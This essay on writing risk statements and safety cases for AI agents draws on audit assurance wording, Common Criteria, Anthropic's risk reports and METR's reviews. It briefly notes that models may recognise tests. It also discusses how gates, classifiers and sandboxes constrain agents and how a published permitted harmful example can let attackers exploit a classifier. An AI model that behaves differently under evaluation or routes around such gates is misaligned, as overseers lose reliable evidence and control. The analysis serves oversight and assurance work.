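A reasonable-assurance conclusion could read, "In our opinion, the gate blocked refunds above €200 in November 2026, in all material respects." A limited-assurance conclusion could read, "Based on the work described below, nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe that the gate failed to block refunds above €200 in November 2026, in any material respect."

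The double negative is deliberately clumsy because it ties the conclusion to the work done, which the practitioner must summarise in the report. A limited assurance report must also warn readers that the practitioner did less work than reasonable assurance would require and that the assurance is substantially lower. A safety case could use the same form for a log search or a short review by an outsider. Jurkovic and colleagues opened their review of Anthropic's report on misaligned behaviour with a similar notice, in which they called the review "relatively lightweight" and stated what they had been able to read.

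The analogy with auditing fails in some important ways, which make the auditor's negative wording easier to borrow than the positive opinion. An auditor usually checks a finished period against criteria that both sides know in advance. The shop wants to know about next month, when the model behind the agent may have changed, and no profession has agreed what an "acceptably safe" agent is. "Reasonable assurance" also refers to a level of work and judgement with no fixed probability, so an AI developer who uses the phrase without following the standard's procedures tells readers very little.

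### Assumptions that buyers can read

Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, requires the vendor to write a security target, a document that describes the product, the threats it should counter and the conditions in which the vendor assumes customers will use it. A laboratory evaluates the product against that document, and buyers can read a version of it as well as the certificate.

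Windows 2000 received a certificate in 2002, at the fourth of the scheme's seven assurance levels. The requirements behind it assumed that users were not hostile and that any system the machine communicated with was under the same management and security policy. A home computer connected to the internet did not meet the second assumption. Readers could find these assumptions in the security target, but could not have guessed them from the word "certified" alone.

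An operator could publish the assumptions behind a gate in the same way. The comparison fits the gate fairly well, because a gate has a version, a configuration and a function that a laboratory can test. It fits the agent much less well, because nobody can write a full specification of what a language model should do in every situation, and an evaluation of one model is weak evidence about its replacement. Publishing an assumption doesn't make it true, so each buyer still has to check whether their own network meets it. An operator also has to keep checking, as the misconfigured evaluation environments of 2026 showed.

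### How Anthropic arrives at "low"

AI developers' risk reports already contain several of these parts. In the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the rating rests on eight numbered claims. They concern what the models could do covertly, how much harm known and unknown faults in the models' aims might cause, and how likely the company's safeguards are to prevent that harm. Claim 7, that the threat modelling is sufficient, serves as the side-claim that Anthropic has considered the ways serious harm could come about. The section also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

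Anthropic concludes that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", but of its four supporting arguments, two reach only "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support the stronger conclusion, but only if they are reasonably independent.

Suppose a reader starts at even odds, and each of four arguments alone would bring the probability down to 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If the arguments are independent, together they bring the odds to 1 to 256, a probability of about 0.4%. If all four rest on the same evidence, the probability stays at 20%. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's arguments surely fall between these two cases, since they range from experience with earlier models to an assessment of the current ones. A safety case that combines arguments should therefore state what they share.

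Readers may also attach different probabilities to the same words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reduces this problem by giving its terms fixed ranges, so that "very unlikely" in its reports means a probability of at most 10%. An operator can define its own terms this way in one line at the top of a safety case.

A change in a risk rating can be more informative than the rating itself. The August report raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic had called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Without that comparison, the rating would not have shown any increase until the risk reached the next category.

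A rating can also change because an assumption turns out to be false. The August report disclosed that Anthropic's filters against bioweapons content had been off for contractor traffic for eleven months. The Next Web puts the unfiltered traffic at 133 million exchanges. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that the rating for known chemical and biological weapons was retroactively downgraded as a result. A low miss rate in tests would not have mattered for traffic the filters never checked. A statement with a scope row for the filters would at least have prompted somebody to ask whether they covered contractor traffic.

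### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the report's section on automated research, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This was arguably true but gave readers too firm an impression. When METR reviewed the section, it could also read a private version of the report.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

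The public sentence presented an uncertain estimate close to a threshold as definitely below it. "Our central estimate is just under 2, and the true figure may already be higher" is about as short and keeps the uncertainty. That uncertainty mattered because METR considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Similarly, if an operator's limit is a 5% miss rate and the test gives 4.8% with an interval from 3% to 8%, "below our limit" is a poor summary because the true rate may be above 5%.

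### What the EU's code asks about acceptance

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and signing it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models must define measurable tiers for each serious risk, explain how they will decide whether the risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors in their assessments and safeguards. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

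They also send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies this judgement and describes how they made the decision, including whether outsiders contributed. The report must list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A deploying company could copy that requirement almost word for word, so that the "until when" row depends on events as well as on a date.

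The code lets each developer set its own tiers, so two signatories could accept quite different risks and both comply. It covers risks from models, so a company that puts an agent behind a gate still has to write its own statement about that gate. Ziosi and colleagues write that open problems remain in deciding how much AI risk to accept.

### A profile for single actions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, set out what a gate should check before it releases one high-risk action, such as a bank transfer. They call their set of requirements EBL-Core. Applied to the shop, it would work roughly like this:

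1. The agent submits the final refund with every detail filled in, including the amount and the account.
2. The gate checks that the refund stays within the limits of the recorded request.
3. The gate checks it against two policies. The shop's root policy comes first, and the team's operational policy may add conditions but can't weaken the root policy.
4. The gate checks every required piece of evidence, such as a supervisor's approval. Evidence that is unknown, missing, expired or contradictory does not count.
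5. If everything passes, the gate can issue a grant for that exact refund. The grant works once, and if the amount changes, the gate has to decide again.

Step 4 applies the distinction between "checked" and "not examined" to each action. A gate that follows this step cannot count a missing approval as approval. Doing so would be the same kind of mistake as counting a missing survey answer as a "no".

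Wu and colleagues also state that conformance does not show that the recorded request matches what the person wanted, that the evidence is true, that every action passes through the gate, or that the payment system carries out the approved action faithfully. In a test with an example money-transfer program, 34 prepared cases and 15 further checks gave the specified results. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts to use one grant produced exactly one transfer. They conclude that the part they tested can run, but do not claim it is ready for production.

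A shop that writes "our refund gate conforms to EBL-Core" is making a claim about how the gate decides. It needs separate evidence that the agent has no other way to move money.

### Whether a list of gaps helps attackers

An operator may fear that publishing a list of gaps will show attackers where to start. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder argued for both default deny and "open design", the principle that a protection mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance of how it works. This principle fits a sandbox better than a classifier. A sandbox's restrictions hold even against attackers who know how it works, but once someone publishes an example of a harmful action that a classifier permits, attackers may be able to use it until the developer changes the classifier.

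Most of a risk statement can be public. GitHub names the kinds of process that its agent firewall does not cover, which warns users without explaining how to bypass the firewall. The shop can publish that its gate does not check whether a customer deserves a refund, and keep the ten cases from its sample in a confidential annex. Common Criteria similarly lets a vendor publish a shortened security target without proprietary details, as long as it keeps what readers need to understand the product's security properties and the scope of the evaluation.

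Someone outside the team has to read the annex, or the operator could hide anything in it. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) removed text that would have increased the risk of misuse or revealed commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. An internal review team and METR could read all of the removed text, and Anthropic asked both whether removing it was appropriate. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

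Withholding evidence for commercial reasons is harder to justify to readers than withholding a working attack. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could speed up other developers. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where evidence is missing. Brinsa quotes METR's view that readers must now rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

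A public version may contain less than the annex, but it should never state its conclusions more confidently than the annex does. Anthropic's sentence about the factor of two breaks that rule. An outside reader of both versions can check for this quickly by comparing the conclusions line by line before reading the evidence.

### Whether decision-makers get a verdict

A risk statement should open with a decision, such as "Approved for refunds of up to €200 until 31 March 2027; the head of customer service accepts estimated losses of up to €7,000 a month." Managers can't tell from nine rows of qualifications whether to deploy the agent. The opening gives them a clear verdict, which records what somebody decided and how much loss they are prepared to answer for, rather than a fact about the agent.

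An uncertain estimate can also start with a headline figure for busy readers, followed by the range for those who have to plan for the worst case. Most of the METR staff who assessed Anthropic concluded that its models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Brinsa, they added that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. One benchmark index gave 1.9 times, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but that interval covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

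A long statement of risk can hide a serious gap in the eighth row of a table, so a gap that could change the decision belongs beside the verdict. For the shop, that gap is whether one order can be refunded repeatedly, which could make the €200 limit nearly useless. The untested currencies can stay in the table if the shop sells almost everything in euros. "No system is perfectly secure" can go, because it is true of every gate and doesn't help the manager choose between them.
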